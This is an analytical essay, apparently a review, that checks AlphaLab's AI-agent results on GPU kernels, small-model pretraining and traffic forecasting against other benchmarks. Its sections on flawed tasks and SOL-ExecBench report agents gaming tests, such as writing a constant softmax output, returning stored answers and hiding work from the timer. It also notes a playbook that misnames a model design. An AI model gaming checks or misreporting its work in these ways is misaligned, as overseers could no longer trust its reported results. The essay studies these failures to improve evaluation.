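AlphaLab's speedups have a long tail. Most lie between 1× and 5×, but Hogan and colleagues describe three kernels at 91.4×, about 75× and about 68×. They don't say whether their mean of 4.4× is arithmetic or geometric. If it is arithmetic, the 110 speedups add up to 484, of which these three kernels contribute 234, and the other 107 average about 2.3×. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean of those 107 is at most 2.3×, and that of all 110 is at most about 2.6×. The true value may be well below that, because 17% of the correct kernels were slower than the compiled reference.

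METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had already adopted the stricter average, the geometric mean, in early 2025. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* counted a task as 1 if every attempt was slower than the reference, and reported an average speedup of 2.01 when taking the best kernel from any of several models. That figure comes from different tasks and much older models, so it is little help in judging AlphaLab's relative skill, but a reader can interpret it without knowing about outliers.

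### A 68-fold speedup from one line of algebra

One of AlphaLab's three extreme kernels computes diag(A)·B. Here A is a list of n numbers, and diag(A) is an n-by-n table with those numbers along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The reference program builds the table and then multiplies it by the matrix B in the ordinary way. Each entry of the result is a sum of n products, but all except one of the products are zero:

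(diag(A)·B)ᵢⱼ = Aᵢ × Bᵢⱼ

If A is (2, 3), the operation doubles the first row of B and triples the second. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the reference does about 69 billion multiplications, while the AlphaLab kernel does only the 17 million that are needed. Its speedup is far below the 4,096-fold reduction in arithmetic because it still has to read B from memory and write out the result, which takes most of its running time.

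The rewrite is correct for every input, so it isn't cheating, and spotting wasted computation is useful in real code. But finding this shortcut requires no special knowledge of GPUs. A programmer could write it in one line of PyTorch, and a custom kernel would probably be little faster than that line, since both would spend their time moving the same data. The 68 mainly measures how wasteful the reference is.

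Other systems found the same shortcut, but their reported speedups were quite different. One of the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested got a speedup of 13. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report 51 for their system and list the task as flawed because its reference implementation is inefficient. Hogan and colleagues give 68 in one place and 73 in another.

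### When the tests accept the wrong thing

Lange and his colleagues at Sakana AI had learned about flawed tasks from experience. In 2025 the company published the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that produced an archive of about 30,000 kernels for KernelBench. Some of its impressive speedups came from weaknesses in the evaluation. Their follow-up paper lists the ways language models exploit such weaknesses: leaving out operations that don't affect the tested output, fitting the code to particular inputs, and relying on assumptions about a network's weights that fail elsewhere.

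One example task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1. The kernel simply writes 1 to the output and appears 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The output is correct only because the task's answer doesn't depend on the input.

Lange and colleagues then screened the first two levels of KernelBench, using criteria based on METR's. They removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, because KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. They also removed tasks whose output barely changes with the input, and tasks whose reference code a language model judged wasteful. Without these tasks, the average speedup of their newer system fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

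The number of flawed tasks is partly a matter of judgement. Their list contains 19 level-1 tasks and about two-thirds of level 2, mostly because of how the language model judged the reference program. METR removed only 45 of the 250 tasks across all three levels. METR also discarded a kernel that was far too fast, probably because the memory it was given still held the reference program's answer.

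The screening also affects AlphaLab's comparison with Sakana. Hogan and colleagues conclude that AlphaLab compares favourably because its mean speedup over plain PyTorch is 3.47, against Sakana's 1.49. But the 1.49 excludes the flawed tasks, while the 3.47 includes them, as diag(A)·B shows. With those tasks included, Sakana's mean is 3.13, and its system attempted all 200 tasks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes a fairer approach. Before comparing its own agents with Sakana's archive on 59 problems, the team reviewed the fastest kernel for each problem. If that kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

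Sakana's longer-term response was a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input shapes and several sets of starting weights, measures time in more than one way, and includes the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the weights. The best forward kernels reached a speedup of about 2.5x, and gains on the backward pass were smaller. When Lange and colleagues tried kernels on shapes that the search had not used, those for two simple operations lost much of their speedup, while those for a block from an image-recognition network kept it. KernelBench uses one fixed shape per task, so it would not have shown this difference.

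Stricter checks still lower the scores of newer models. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) gave each model five attempts per task and took the geometric mean speedup over the correct kernels. No model reached 1 on any level, although several solved more than 95% of the tasks correctly. A search agent makes far more than five attempts, so the result doesn't contradict AlphaLab's, but it suggests that most of the gains on such tasks have to come from the search.

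### Measuring the distance to a hardware limit

A speedup always depends on the reference, so Nvidia built a benchmark around a different yardstick. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and estimated the shortest possible running time for each on Nvidia's B200 processor. They call it the speed of light (SOL). A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain number of bytes, and the processor has a top speed for both:

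limit = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes ÷ peak memory speed)

The score measures how far a kernel has moved from a baseline towards that limit:

SOL score = (baseline time − limit) ÷ [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose two kernels each cut the running time from 100 microseconds to 50, a speedup of 2. If the limit for the first is 50 microseconds, it scores 1 and cannot run any faster. If the limit for the second is 5 microseconds, it scores 0.68 and could still become ten times as fast. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit.

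*SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool behind these limits, estimates that perfect kernels would give a geometric mean speedup over plain PyTorch of 4.3 times on KernelBench level 1 and 21.6 times on level 2. AlphaLab's speedup of about 75 times on a level-1 summation is so far above the level-1 mean that it needs a separate check. It may be real, but it could also come from a poor reference or a faulty test.

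The tool estimates the limit from the shapes of the data, not the values, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on structure, like the zeros in diag(A). A correct kernel could therefore beat the estimated limit, and Nvidia treats any such result as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the estimate. The baseline is also secret and may change between releases, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

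A better scale doesn't stop cheating either. When Nvidia's own agents worked on the problems, the checks flagged 14.5% of their submissions. Some returned stored answers, and others moved the work to where the timer didn't measure it. The evaluator now gives each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, clears the processor's cache and uses a language model to inspect the code.

### What a kernel specialist's lead implies

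By late 2026, systems built only for kernels held the top places on this benchmark. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that ranked first on three of the benchmark's four boards on 11 November. It scored 0.823 on single operations, 0.819 on fused operations and 0.910 on low-precision kernels. *ForgeKernel* (2026), another kernel-only system, led the fourth board at the end of October with 0.815.

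By coincidence, Qu and colleagues also report an average speedup of 4.40, but the number has a very different basis from AlphaLab's:

| | AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 | CompoundingKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Type of average | Unspecified, probably arithmetic | Geometric |
| Tasks included | 110 with a correct kernel, out of 200 | All 209 on the three boards |
| Reference | `torch.compile` | PyTorch programs already optimised by Nvidia's agents |
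| Who timed the kernels | AlphaLab's own evaluator | Nvidia's site |

CompoundingKernel's average speedup over `torch.compile` was 11.2 on Amazon's own processors, which ran at a higher clock speed than Nvidia's. Its median speedup on the official timing was 3.78, close to the mean, so the result doesn't depend on outliers, even though one kernel was 1,062 times as fast as the baseline. Two of the 209 kernels were slower than the baseline.

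The system runs more than a thousand copies of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. For each problem, one copy reads an archive of all the correct kernels, picks one to build on and suggests a direction. Other copies write and time the new versions. The agents never see official scores. Code outside the model decides whether a kernel is correct, and it tests promising kernels on extra shapes. On one problem, the fastest early kernel had a speedup of 5.73 and passed every official test, but it lost accuracy on longer inputs. The repaired version had a speedup of only 4.17, and the search built on it and eventually reached 15.20.

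AlphaLab can't be ranked directly against the specialists because they worked on different tasks. Recursive's more general system did run on SOL-ExecBench, averaging 0.754 over all four boards in June. CompoundingKernel averaged about 0.835 over its three boards in November, so the general system had left room for improvement. The gap can't be attributed to generality, however, because the results are five months apart and the teams did not match their base models or computing budgets.

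Qu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that expert knowledge of kernels explains little of their lead. They required half of their agents to consult reference documents on kernel writing and made it optional for the rest. Over 233 problems, the final speedups were about the same, with a ratio of 0.981. In another test, a language model that chose which kernel to develop next beat a hand-coded search rule on 35 of 38 problems when both had the same amount of time. The model had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and when both had the same number of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Both tests used earlier versions of the system and ran once, but they suggest that the main advantage is the number of reliable measurements.

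A general agent could use a similar archive and search in other domains. The fast measurements would be harder to carry over because they relied on kernel-specific engineering. For example, one restart moved code compilation out of the time reserved on each processor and made several smaller changes, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold. Qu and colleagues state that their work does not show that the method transfers to other hardware or benchmarks. Measuring what specialisation adds would require running a general and a specialist harness on the same problems, with the same base model, processors and hours.

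## Checking a language-model pretraining result

In AlphaLab's pretraining task, the agent writes a script that trains a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters for 20 minutes on one H100 processor. The evaluator then measures the model's error in bits per byte, where lower is better, on text that the model did not train on. All of the text comes from PleIAs SYNTH, a collection of synthetic questions and answers, about 81% of them in English. AlphaLab reached 0.758 bits per byte with Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model, 0.869 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.970 with GPT-5.2.

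Hogan and colleagues describe Opus's score as 22% better than GPT-5.2's. (The 22% in their abstract instead compares GPT-5.2's full campaign with a single answer from GPT-5.2.) Each model's score is the best result of one campaign. These scores can't be compared with those from Karpathy's autoresearch script, which uses different text and a five-minute limit.

All three base models had the same harness, processors and nominal budget, so Hogan and colleagues attribute the differences in outcome to the models. Chance also affects the outcome when each model runs once, but GPT-5.2's four repeat campaigns never got below 0.964, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.21. These results don't show what Opus did better.

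### What produced the gap

The paper gives two main reasons for the gap between Opus and GPT-5.2: 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, against 3% of Opus's, and Opus settled on wider networks with fewer layers. Sonnet's results cast doubt on the first reason. Sonnet had a failure rate of 64%, with 27 usable scores from 76 experiments to GPT-5.2's 28, yet its best model beat GPT-5.2's by 0.10. AlphaLab's campaigns also tend to come within 5% of their final score after 25 to 30 experiments, so a few more successful runs would probably not have closed the gap.

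The network's shape doesn't explain much by itself either, because GPT-5.2 tried similar shapes. The table pairs runs from the two campaigns that had roughly the same number of layers and 86 to 100 million parameters. The text column is an estimate from the reported processing speeds.

| Layers | GPT-5.2: bits per byte | GPT-5.2: text read (million bytes) | Opus 4.6: bits per byte | Opus 4.6: text read (million bytes) |
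|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.067 | 360 | 0.758 | 1,040 |
| 12 | 1.094 | 360–400 | 0.762 | 1,080 |
| 20 | 1.106 | 300 | 1.126 | 610 |
| 24 | 0.979 | 370 | 1.130 | 250 |

With 10 or 12 layers, Opus's models were about 0.3 better than GPT-5.2's. With 20 layers they were slightly worse, and with 24 they were 0.15 worse. The two campaigns must differ in something other than model shape, and the amount of training text is an obvious candidate.

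Opus's models read more text mainly because they used a different *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into the units a model predicts. GPT-5.2's best model predicted one byte at a time, from a vocabulary of 256. Opus used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Its vocabulary had 32,768 tokens with an average length of about 5.38 bytes. The two winning models processed tokens at nearly the same speed, but Opus's tokens covered far more text:

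Opus 4.6: 194 million tokens × 5.38 bytes per token ≈ 1,040 million bytes

GPT-5.2: 202 million tokens × 1 byte per token = 202 million bytes

This is calculated from the paper's figures; Hogan and colleagues don't report it. They mention that a better tokeniser may have compensated for lower speed, but leave this out of their main explanation. The tokeniser also affected how much preceding text each model could use. Opus's winner had a context of 512 tokens, or about 2,750 bytes, while GPT-5.2's had a context of 1,024 bytes.

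More text was not enough on its own. Another of GPT-5.2's models was the same size as its winner but ran five times as fast, so it trained on about 1,010 million bytes, nearly as much as Opus's winner. It scored 0.985, slightly worse than GPT-5.2's winner, which had trained on a fifth as much text. But it had only 33.7 million parameters, against 98.2 million for Opus's winner. GPT-5.2 never trained a large model on that much text. Doing so would have taken a lot of compute, because a byte-level model makes over five times as many predictions as Opus's model to cover the same passage. Opus's longer tokens allowed it to train a large model on that much text.

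The tokeniser wasn't enough on its own either. Opus's 20-layer model probably used the same kind of tokeniser, since its parameter count fits a vocabulary of 32,768, but it still scored 1.126. Learning rates, data handling and other settings also varied between runs. The tokeniser is the most likely large contributor, but the published results can't isolate its effect. Running Opus's winning script with single-byte tokens and GPT-5.2's with the larger vocabulary would help a great deal, and each run would take 20 minutes.

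GPT-5.2 seems to have first chosen byte tokenisation for convenience. While exploring the data, it noted that the score is easy to calculate when every token is exactly one byte long. Hogan and colleagues later give "use byte tokenization" as an example of a lesson that Workers don't have to rediscover because it is in the playbook. If the tokeniser mattered as much as these figures suggest, AlphaLab's memory helped preserve one of the decisions that most hurt GPT-5.2's results.

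### Checking the score itself

The two winners' raw losses can't be compared because their models use different tokenisers. Converted back from bits per byte, the losses are about 2.83 nats per token for Opus's model and 0.67 for GPT-5.2's. Bits per byte corrects for the different token lengths, provided that the average number of bytes per token is right for the validation text. If the true average were 5.11 instead of 5.38, Opus's score would rise from 0.758 to 0.798, while GPT-5.2's score doesn't depend on such an average.

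A second check is whether every model predicted the same text. Each item in SYNTH has a question and an answer, and GPT-5.2's agent could train on both or on the answer alone. In tests of about 90 seconds, putting the question before the answer improved the score from roughly 3.00 to 2.46. GPT-5.2's best run included the questions, while the fast run that read five times as much text used only answers. An answer is easier to predict once the model has read the question, and the questions may be easier or harder to predict than the answers. If the validation text changed along with the training text, the leaderboard mixed scores from two different tests. Hogan and colleagues do not state whether it did.

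Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Other jobs on the same machine slowed some training runs, which added about 0.05 bits per byte of noise, according to the paper. Opus's three best models scored 0.7578, 0.7587 and 0.7624, so the gap between first and third is about a tenth of the noise. A Worker nevertheless credited the winner's lead over the third model to having fewer layers, and speculated about how the extra speed compounds over 20 minutes. The explanation is plausible, but a gap this small could be due to noise.

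Similar caution applies to AlphaLab's findings on *optimisers*, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW is the standard choice. Muon, a newer method, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. After six direct comparisons, Opus wrote in its playbook that Muon was "Always 5–12% worse than AdamW". But Sonnet's four best models all used Muon, combined with AdamW for some of the weights.

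These findings are compatible. Opus's best 16-layer model with AdamW processed 141,000 tokens a second and scored 0.782, while the Muon versions processed 50,000 to 114,000 and scored worse, at 0.828 to 0.862. Muon may have lost because it was slow in Opus's code, or because another job was using the processor, rather than because its updates were worse. Sonnet's result doesn't settle the question, since its Muon models were still well behind Opus's AdamW models. The word "always" turned a finding about one set of scripts into a general rule, which every later Worker in the campaign read.

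### A public contest with a stricter test

Muon owes much of its reputation to the *NanoGPT speedrun*, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. AlphaLab's developers modelled their task on it but swapped the fixed quantity and the one being optimised. In the speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28, and the fastest wins. A raw loss works as the target because every entrant's model predicts the same tokens.

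On the contest's time track, entrants try to reach the target in the fewest seconds on eight H100 processors. On its optimizer track, they try to reach it in the fewest training steps (updates of the weights). The difference matters for judging what an agent has achieved. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a history of the time track up to October 2025, estimates that ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds altogether, and that six pieces of engineering, such as faster attention code, saved about 9. None of the 16 saved more than 4 seconds by itself. Counting steps removes most of the benefit of engineering. It also prevents a busy processor from changing the score, which could happen in AlphaLab.

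Two runs of the same script end with slightly different losses because their random starting weights differ. An entrant who ran a script often enough could get below the target of 3.28 by luck. The rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, therefore require evidence at p < 0.01 that the script's *mean* loss is at or below 3.28. This means that if the true mean were above 3.28, results as good as the entrant's would occur less than 1% of the time.

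Prime Intellect, a company that builds infrastructure for training AI models, set a stricter bar when it put agents on the optimizer track in August 2026. To claim a record, an agent had to train its script eight times from fixed seeds that it could not change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates that a script passes this test by luck about once in a thousand tries. The margin is 0.00141, so the figures imply that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013:

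0.00141 ≈ 3.09 × 0.0013 ÷ √8

A result 3.09 standard errors from the mean corresponds to one chance in a thousand. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, 0.0013 nats is about 0.0004 bits per byte. The noise that Hogan and colleagues report for AlphaLab is more than a hundred times larger. The contest can therefore detect improvements that would be too small to distinguish from noise in AlphaLab's results.

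Prime Intellect's stricter test also raised the baseline script's step count, from the 3,250 the contest had accepted to 3,290.

### How the agents did without the internet

The speedrun's two years of public records make it unusually good for comparing agents with people, but agents can also easily copy those records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) used them to test whether agents could reproduce known advances. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent received the script behind one record and had to match the next. Some versions also included a hint, which ranged from pseudocode to a paper-style description. The agents of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

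By May 2026, agents were setting new records. Prime Intellect had agents work on the optimizer track with access to other people's entries, in an experiment that took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 processor-hours. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they produced few new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. When left unattended, Claude Opus repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex kept running but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

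For the August experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. It gave 18 base models the baseline script and eight H200 processors per run, and told them that a better method existed. Everything else had to come from the agents' experiments or from what the base models had learned in training. The company made 153 runs, usually at least three per model, then continued the most promising run after 24 hours.

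The main score is the share of the distance between the baseline and the human record that an agent covered:

share closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600)

The human figure of 2,600 steps came from a claim that the contest had not yet accepted. It also had not passed the stricter test, which could make the human lead look slightly larger than it was. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives results for every model, including these:

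| Base model and harness | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Share closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | not given | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
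| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 213 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5's final lead is partly due to its running for almost nine days, since half of its improvement came after the first day. At 24 hours, it had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 5 about 36%, so they were already first and second, but much closer together. The number of experiments explains less of the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 and finished 122 steps behind it.

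Most models came up with similar ideas. Prime Intellect attributes the differences between them to how they ran experiments and interpreted noisy results. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of methods after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation method because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and reserved all eight for changes likely to pass.

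They also revisited earlier conclusions. Opus 5 returned to a setting that had not helped earlier, tuned it within a newer recipe and set a record. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record after another change made them unnecessary. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. A greedy loop that tries one change at a time would revert the first change in each pair. In AlphaLab, by contrast, a line in the playbook ruled out Muon for the rest of the campaign.

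Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agents that the same script with the same seed gives slightly different losses each time, because GPU calculations are not fully repeatable. Agents discovered this in 42 of roughly 100 runs. The variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so comparing two scripts on the same seed reveals smaller improvements without extra compute. Several models redesigned their tests to take advantage of this.

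None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published work. They included better ways to rescale updates, limits on the size of weights, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Without internet access, the agents could not copy the latest entries, but they could still draw on what their base models had learned from papers and code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best models can choose, implement and combine known techniques without help, but weaker evidence that they can invent new ones.

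The results also do not give a precise ranking. Prime Intellect warns that the benchmark has high variance, and the company continued only the best early run for each model, which favours runs that started well by chance. Kimi K3 appears twice, with different harnesses, and the 44-step difference between its results could come from the harness, the number of days or chance.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

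The time track has a longer history, with 77 successive records that cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Four are credited jointly to people and AI agents. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting for months. The records don't show how much direction people gave these agents, or how many attempts failed.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 29 improvements that cut the record time from 214.2 to 132.2 seconds. The median gain was 1.2%, and the largest was 7.6%. During the same period, a new timing method and a new version of PyTorch raised the record time from 176 to 180.8 seconds, a bigger change than most of the improvements. Checking a claim to have beaten a record by 2% or 3% therefore requires running the new script and the record script on the same machine with the same software.

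Recursive's June 2026 record was another small improvement. By late October the record had fallen to 39.9 seconds, and Herman Brunborg then reported 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg's method builds on an old idea, the n-gram model. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by looking up what followed the same run elsewhere. Brunborg gives the neural network retrieved hints of this kind as it makes its predictions, which presumably leaves it less to learn. The method made training about 6 times as fast in one step, while all the earlier changes together, which had brought the record from 214.2 seconds to 39.9, made it 5.4 times as fast.

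Years of small improvements to one script had thus left a much larger gain available to someone who changed the approach. An agent that starts from a highly tuned script and keeps only immediate improvements is unlikely to find such a gain, because a new component often needs several other changes before it helps, and its first version may be slower than the existing script. But one spectacular success, picked out afterwards, doesn't show that radical changes usually work better, since the public record omits the radical ideas that failed.

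The 6.7-second result also raises the question of whether a loss of 3.28 still shows that a network has learned about as much as GPT-2 had. A network that reaches this loss with the help of lookups may predict text just as well, but it may not have learned as much, and the methods that produce it quickly may not be the ones people want for larger models.

Testing a trained model on a different task is one way to find out how useful a lower loss is. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) chose architectures and training methods by bits per byte, measured only on the commands and edits that coding agents wrote in 495 held-out sessions. Chai then tested the models on 91 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. One with 22.8 million parameters, not counting its token tables, solved 3, and one with 905 million solved 34. Hogan and colleagues report no comparable test for AlphaLab's models, so it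 is unclear whether the recipe that scored 0.758 on synthetic questions and answers would also produce the most useful model.

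## Checking a forecasting result

In AlphaLab's traffic task, the agent must build a model that predicts the readings of 862 freeway sensors for the next 24 hours. The data cover about 14,000 hours, or 19 months. In the test, the model makes seven forecasts for each sensor, each starting later than the last (*rolling windows*). The evaluator pools the errors from all 6,034 forecasts, each with 24 values, into a single RMSE. Traffic repeats from week to week, so good forecasts are clearly possible, which was much less certain in the exchange-rate experiment.

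Hogan and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.02142 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.02204 with GPT-5.2. According to their abstract, AlphaLab "beats standard baselines by 23-25%", but both percentages are improvements over one very simple baseline.

### The baseline behind the 25%

The *seasonal naive* forecast repeats the reading from the same hour a week earlier. Copying the previous day would work less well, because weekday readings average 1.42 times weekend ones and the forecast would go wrong every Saturday and Monday. The weekly forecast needs no training and has an RMSE of about 0.0287, compared with 0.0446 for repeating the latest reading. Opus's model has an RMSE of 0.02142, which is 25% lower than the weekly forecast's.

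This baseline's weakness is that it copies the effects of last week's accidents and bad weather along with the regular pattern. Suppose traffic followed a fixed weekly pattern plus independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The naive forecast would include last week's noise and miss this week's, so its RMSE would be √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.41σ. A model that predicted only the weekly pattern, but did so exactly, would have an RMSE of σ, which is 29% lower. Real traffic is less regular. In the paper's results, a seasonal average, which should do well in the simplified case, has an RMSE of 0.0341, worse than the naive forecast. The calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a 25% gain is not surprising for a competent model.

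Published models are a harder comparison. The best published figure that Hogan and colleagues list is 0.0249, for DeepAR, a recurrent neural network from 2019. Opus's result is 14% lower and GPT-5.2's is 11% lower. These percentages are approximate because the published figures follow each paper's own test protocol.

### Tuned versions of published models

AlphaLab's agents did not invent a new kind of forecasting model. They searched the literature, wrote their own versions of published model families and tuned them. Opus's winner is a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a 2021 design that combines recurrence with attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs different parts of its input. Hogan and colleagues think that the gap between the published figures and their own comes from tuning and not from new architecture. Their results for individual families support this:

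| Model | Published RMSE | AlphaLab's version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.0249 | 0.0251 |
| TiDE | 0.0281 | 0.0230 |
| PatchTST | 0.0311 | 0.0226 |
| DLinear | 0.0335 | 0.0234 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0287 | 0.0287 |

DLinear is essentially a linear formula applied to past readings. AlphaLab's version still achieves almost three-quarters of the improvement that Opus's TFT makes over the naive forecast, so a very simple model with good settings can achieve most of the headline gain.

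The order of the models also changes. DeepAR is the best of the four in the published figures but the worst in AlphaLab's reruns, where PatchTST is best. The published figures for PatchTST and DLinear are worse than repeating last week's readings, which suggests that they came from unsuitable settings or a slightly different measurement. Rankings this unstable on a standard dataset are weak evidence of which model family is better. They also make it easy to claim progress, because a carefully tuned model will usually beat other people's models at their default settings.

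Opus chose TFT on thin evidence. After about ten experiments, TFT had an RMSE of roughly 0.0226, against 0.0227 for PatchTST. From the fifteenth experiment on, the Strategist used almost the whole budget to refine TFT and correct its output, which lowered the RMSE by another 5%. According to Opus's playbook, training the model directly on squared error, which is what RMSE measures, lowered it by 3.9%. Raising *dropout*, a setting that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less, lowered it by about 2%. Opus worked as a competent forecaster ordinarily would, including running fourteen experiments on correcting the finished forecasts that achieved nothing useful.

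Hogan and colleagues call GPT-5.2's winning model an iTransformer, but the code printed in their appendix is for a more conventional Transformer with the hour, the day of the week and the sensor's identity as extra inputs. An iTransformer treats each sensor as one unit and lets the network compare sensors with each other. In the printed code, each unit is a single hour from a single sensor, and the network never processes two sensors together. The wrong name doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. But GPT-5.2 recorded in its playbook that iTransformer was the strongest family, and at least going by the printed code, it had not tested that design.

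The appendix also contains a much better score that is missing from the main results. There, Hogan and colleagues credit GPT-5.2 with an RMSE of 0.01837 "in the full evaluation", after it added a correction to the same type of model:

corrected forecast = aₕ × forecast + bₕ

The correction uses a different pair of numbers, aₕ and bₕ, for each of the 24 hours ahead. A score of 0.01837 would be 36% better than the naive forecast and 14% better than Opus's result, so GPT-5.2 would have won the traffic task instead of Opus. But the best score in the appendix's list of GPT-5.2's ten best experiments is 0.02204. Hogan and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that GPT-5.2 fitted the correction's 48 numbers to the test readings, which would make the correction look far too good. Another is a mix-up of scores, since GPT-5.2 noted in its playbook that some experiments had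 reported results from quick trials on 10 forecasts instead of all 6,034. Until someone reproduces the lower figure, 0.02204 is the safer one to use.

A fairer comparison would test AlphaLab against a conventional tool that can also tune its models. AutoGluon, for example, has a forecasting version that fits a range of statistical and neural models and combines them without a language model. Hogan and colleagues mention AutoGluon as related work but don't report running it on the traffic data. Their results include an unexplained "Weighted Ensemble" with an RMSE of 0.0346, but it is a poor substitute for a well-configured tool because it does worse than a forecast that repeats last week's readings.

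Such a comparison would take little compute. Opus's winning model trained in 27 minutes on one H100, so the four processors that AlphaLab used could train more than 200 models of that size in a day, enough for a standard hyperparameter search over TFT and several competing models. If the search also reached about 0.0215, AlphaLab's contribution would be to save someone the work of setting it up. That could still be worth the roughly $200 that Opus's campaign cost in model fees.

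### Choosing the winner on the test data

A test score is a fair estimate of future performance only if nobody used it to make decisions. *Choosing on the test set* means using test scores to decide what to try next or which model to report. Even if no model trains on the test readings, this favours designs that happen to suit the test period.

The excerpts that Hogan and colleagues publish suggest that test scores steered the search on the traffic task, and that the published results are the best of those scores. The background document describes the test set as 6,034 entries, and the evaluation code checks that every score covers exactly 6,034 forecasts. A Worker reports the RMSE of GPT-5.2's best model over those forecasts and calls it the best so far. The Strategist reads such reports, together with the leaderboard, before it proposes more experiments.

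The excerpts are inconclusive because the full code could contain a separate validation period. In Hogan and colleagues' mid-2026 presentation, Rappazzo mentioned a private validation set in connection with AlphaLab's leaderboard, but the paper does not describe one for the traffic data.

The likely error depends on how much luck affects each score. If 50 models were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 0.0002, about 1%, the best-scoring model would look about 0.00045 better than it really was. This distortion is known as a *selection effect*. It is small compared with the 0.0073 by which Opus's model beats the naive forecast, but it is most of the 0.0006 gap between Opus's model and GPT-5.2's, so the test gives little reason to think either is better.

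Luck could also play a bigger part than this, because the 6,034 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. The seven windows cover a single week if they follow each other directly, as they usually do in tests of this kind. The 862 sensors aren't independent either, since their readings have an average correlation of about 0.56 and a storm or a public holiday affects most of them at once.

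The evidence is weaker when counted by days instead of forecasts. If two models were equally good and the days were independent, a given model would still win on at least five of the seven days 23% of the time. Hogan and colleagues do not publish results by day, so readers can't check how consistently Opus's model won.

The remedy is to divide the data by purpose. For traffic, the agents could train on the early months and score experiments on the next few weeks during the search. They would then use the following week to choose between the finalists and the last week to produce the published score, which nobody would see until the choice was final. The periods have to stay in this order. If the evaluator picked hours at random, a model could train on 7 a.m. and 9 a.m. and then be tested on 8 a.m., which would be very easy to predict. AlphaLab 2.0 partly does this by keeping separate scores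 for the agents and the user.

### How much a hidden evaluation can change

Two groups that share some members have measured this problem on *MLE-bench*, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. In each, the agent trains a model and submits predictions for test data whose answers it doesn't have. It wins a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

Toledo and colleagues ran several agents on 22 of these competitions. The agents judged their own solutions by *cross-validation*. They split the training data into five parts, trained five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averaged the scores on the left-out parts. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts.

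The researchers then picked each agent's solution with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method, because the agents had often found a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one. Real competitors couldn't choose this way, since the test answers are secret. The increase also somewhat overstates how much the agents could gain by choosing better, because a solution with the best test score has probably had some luck on the test data.

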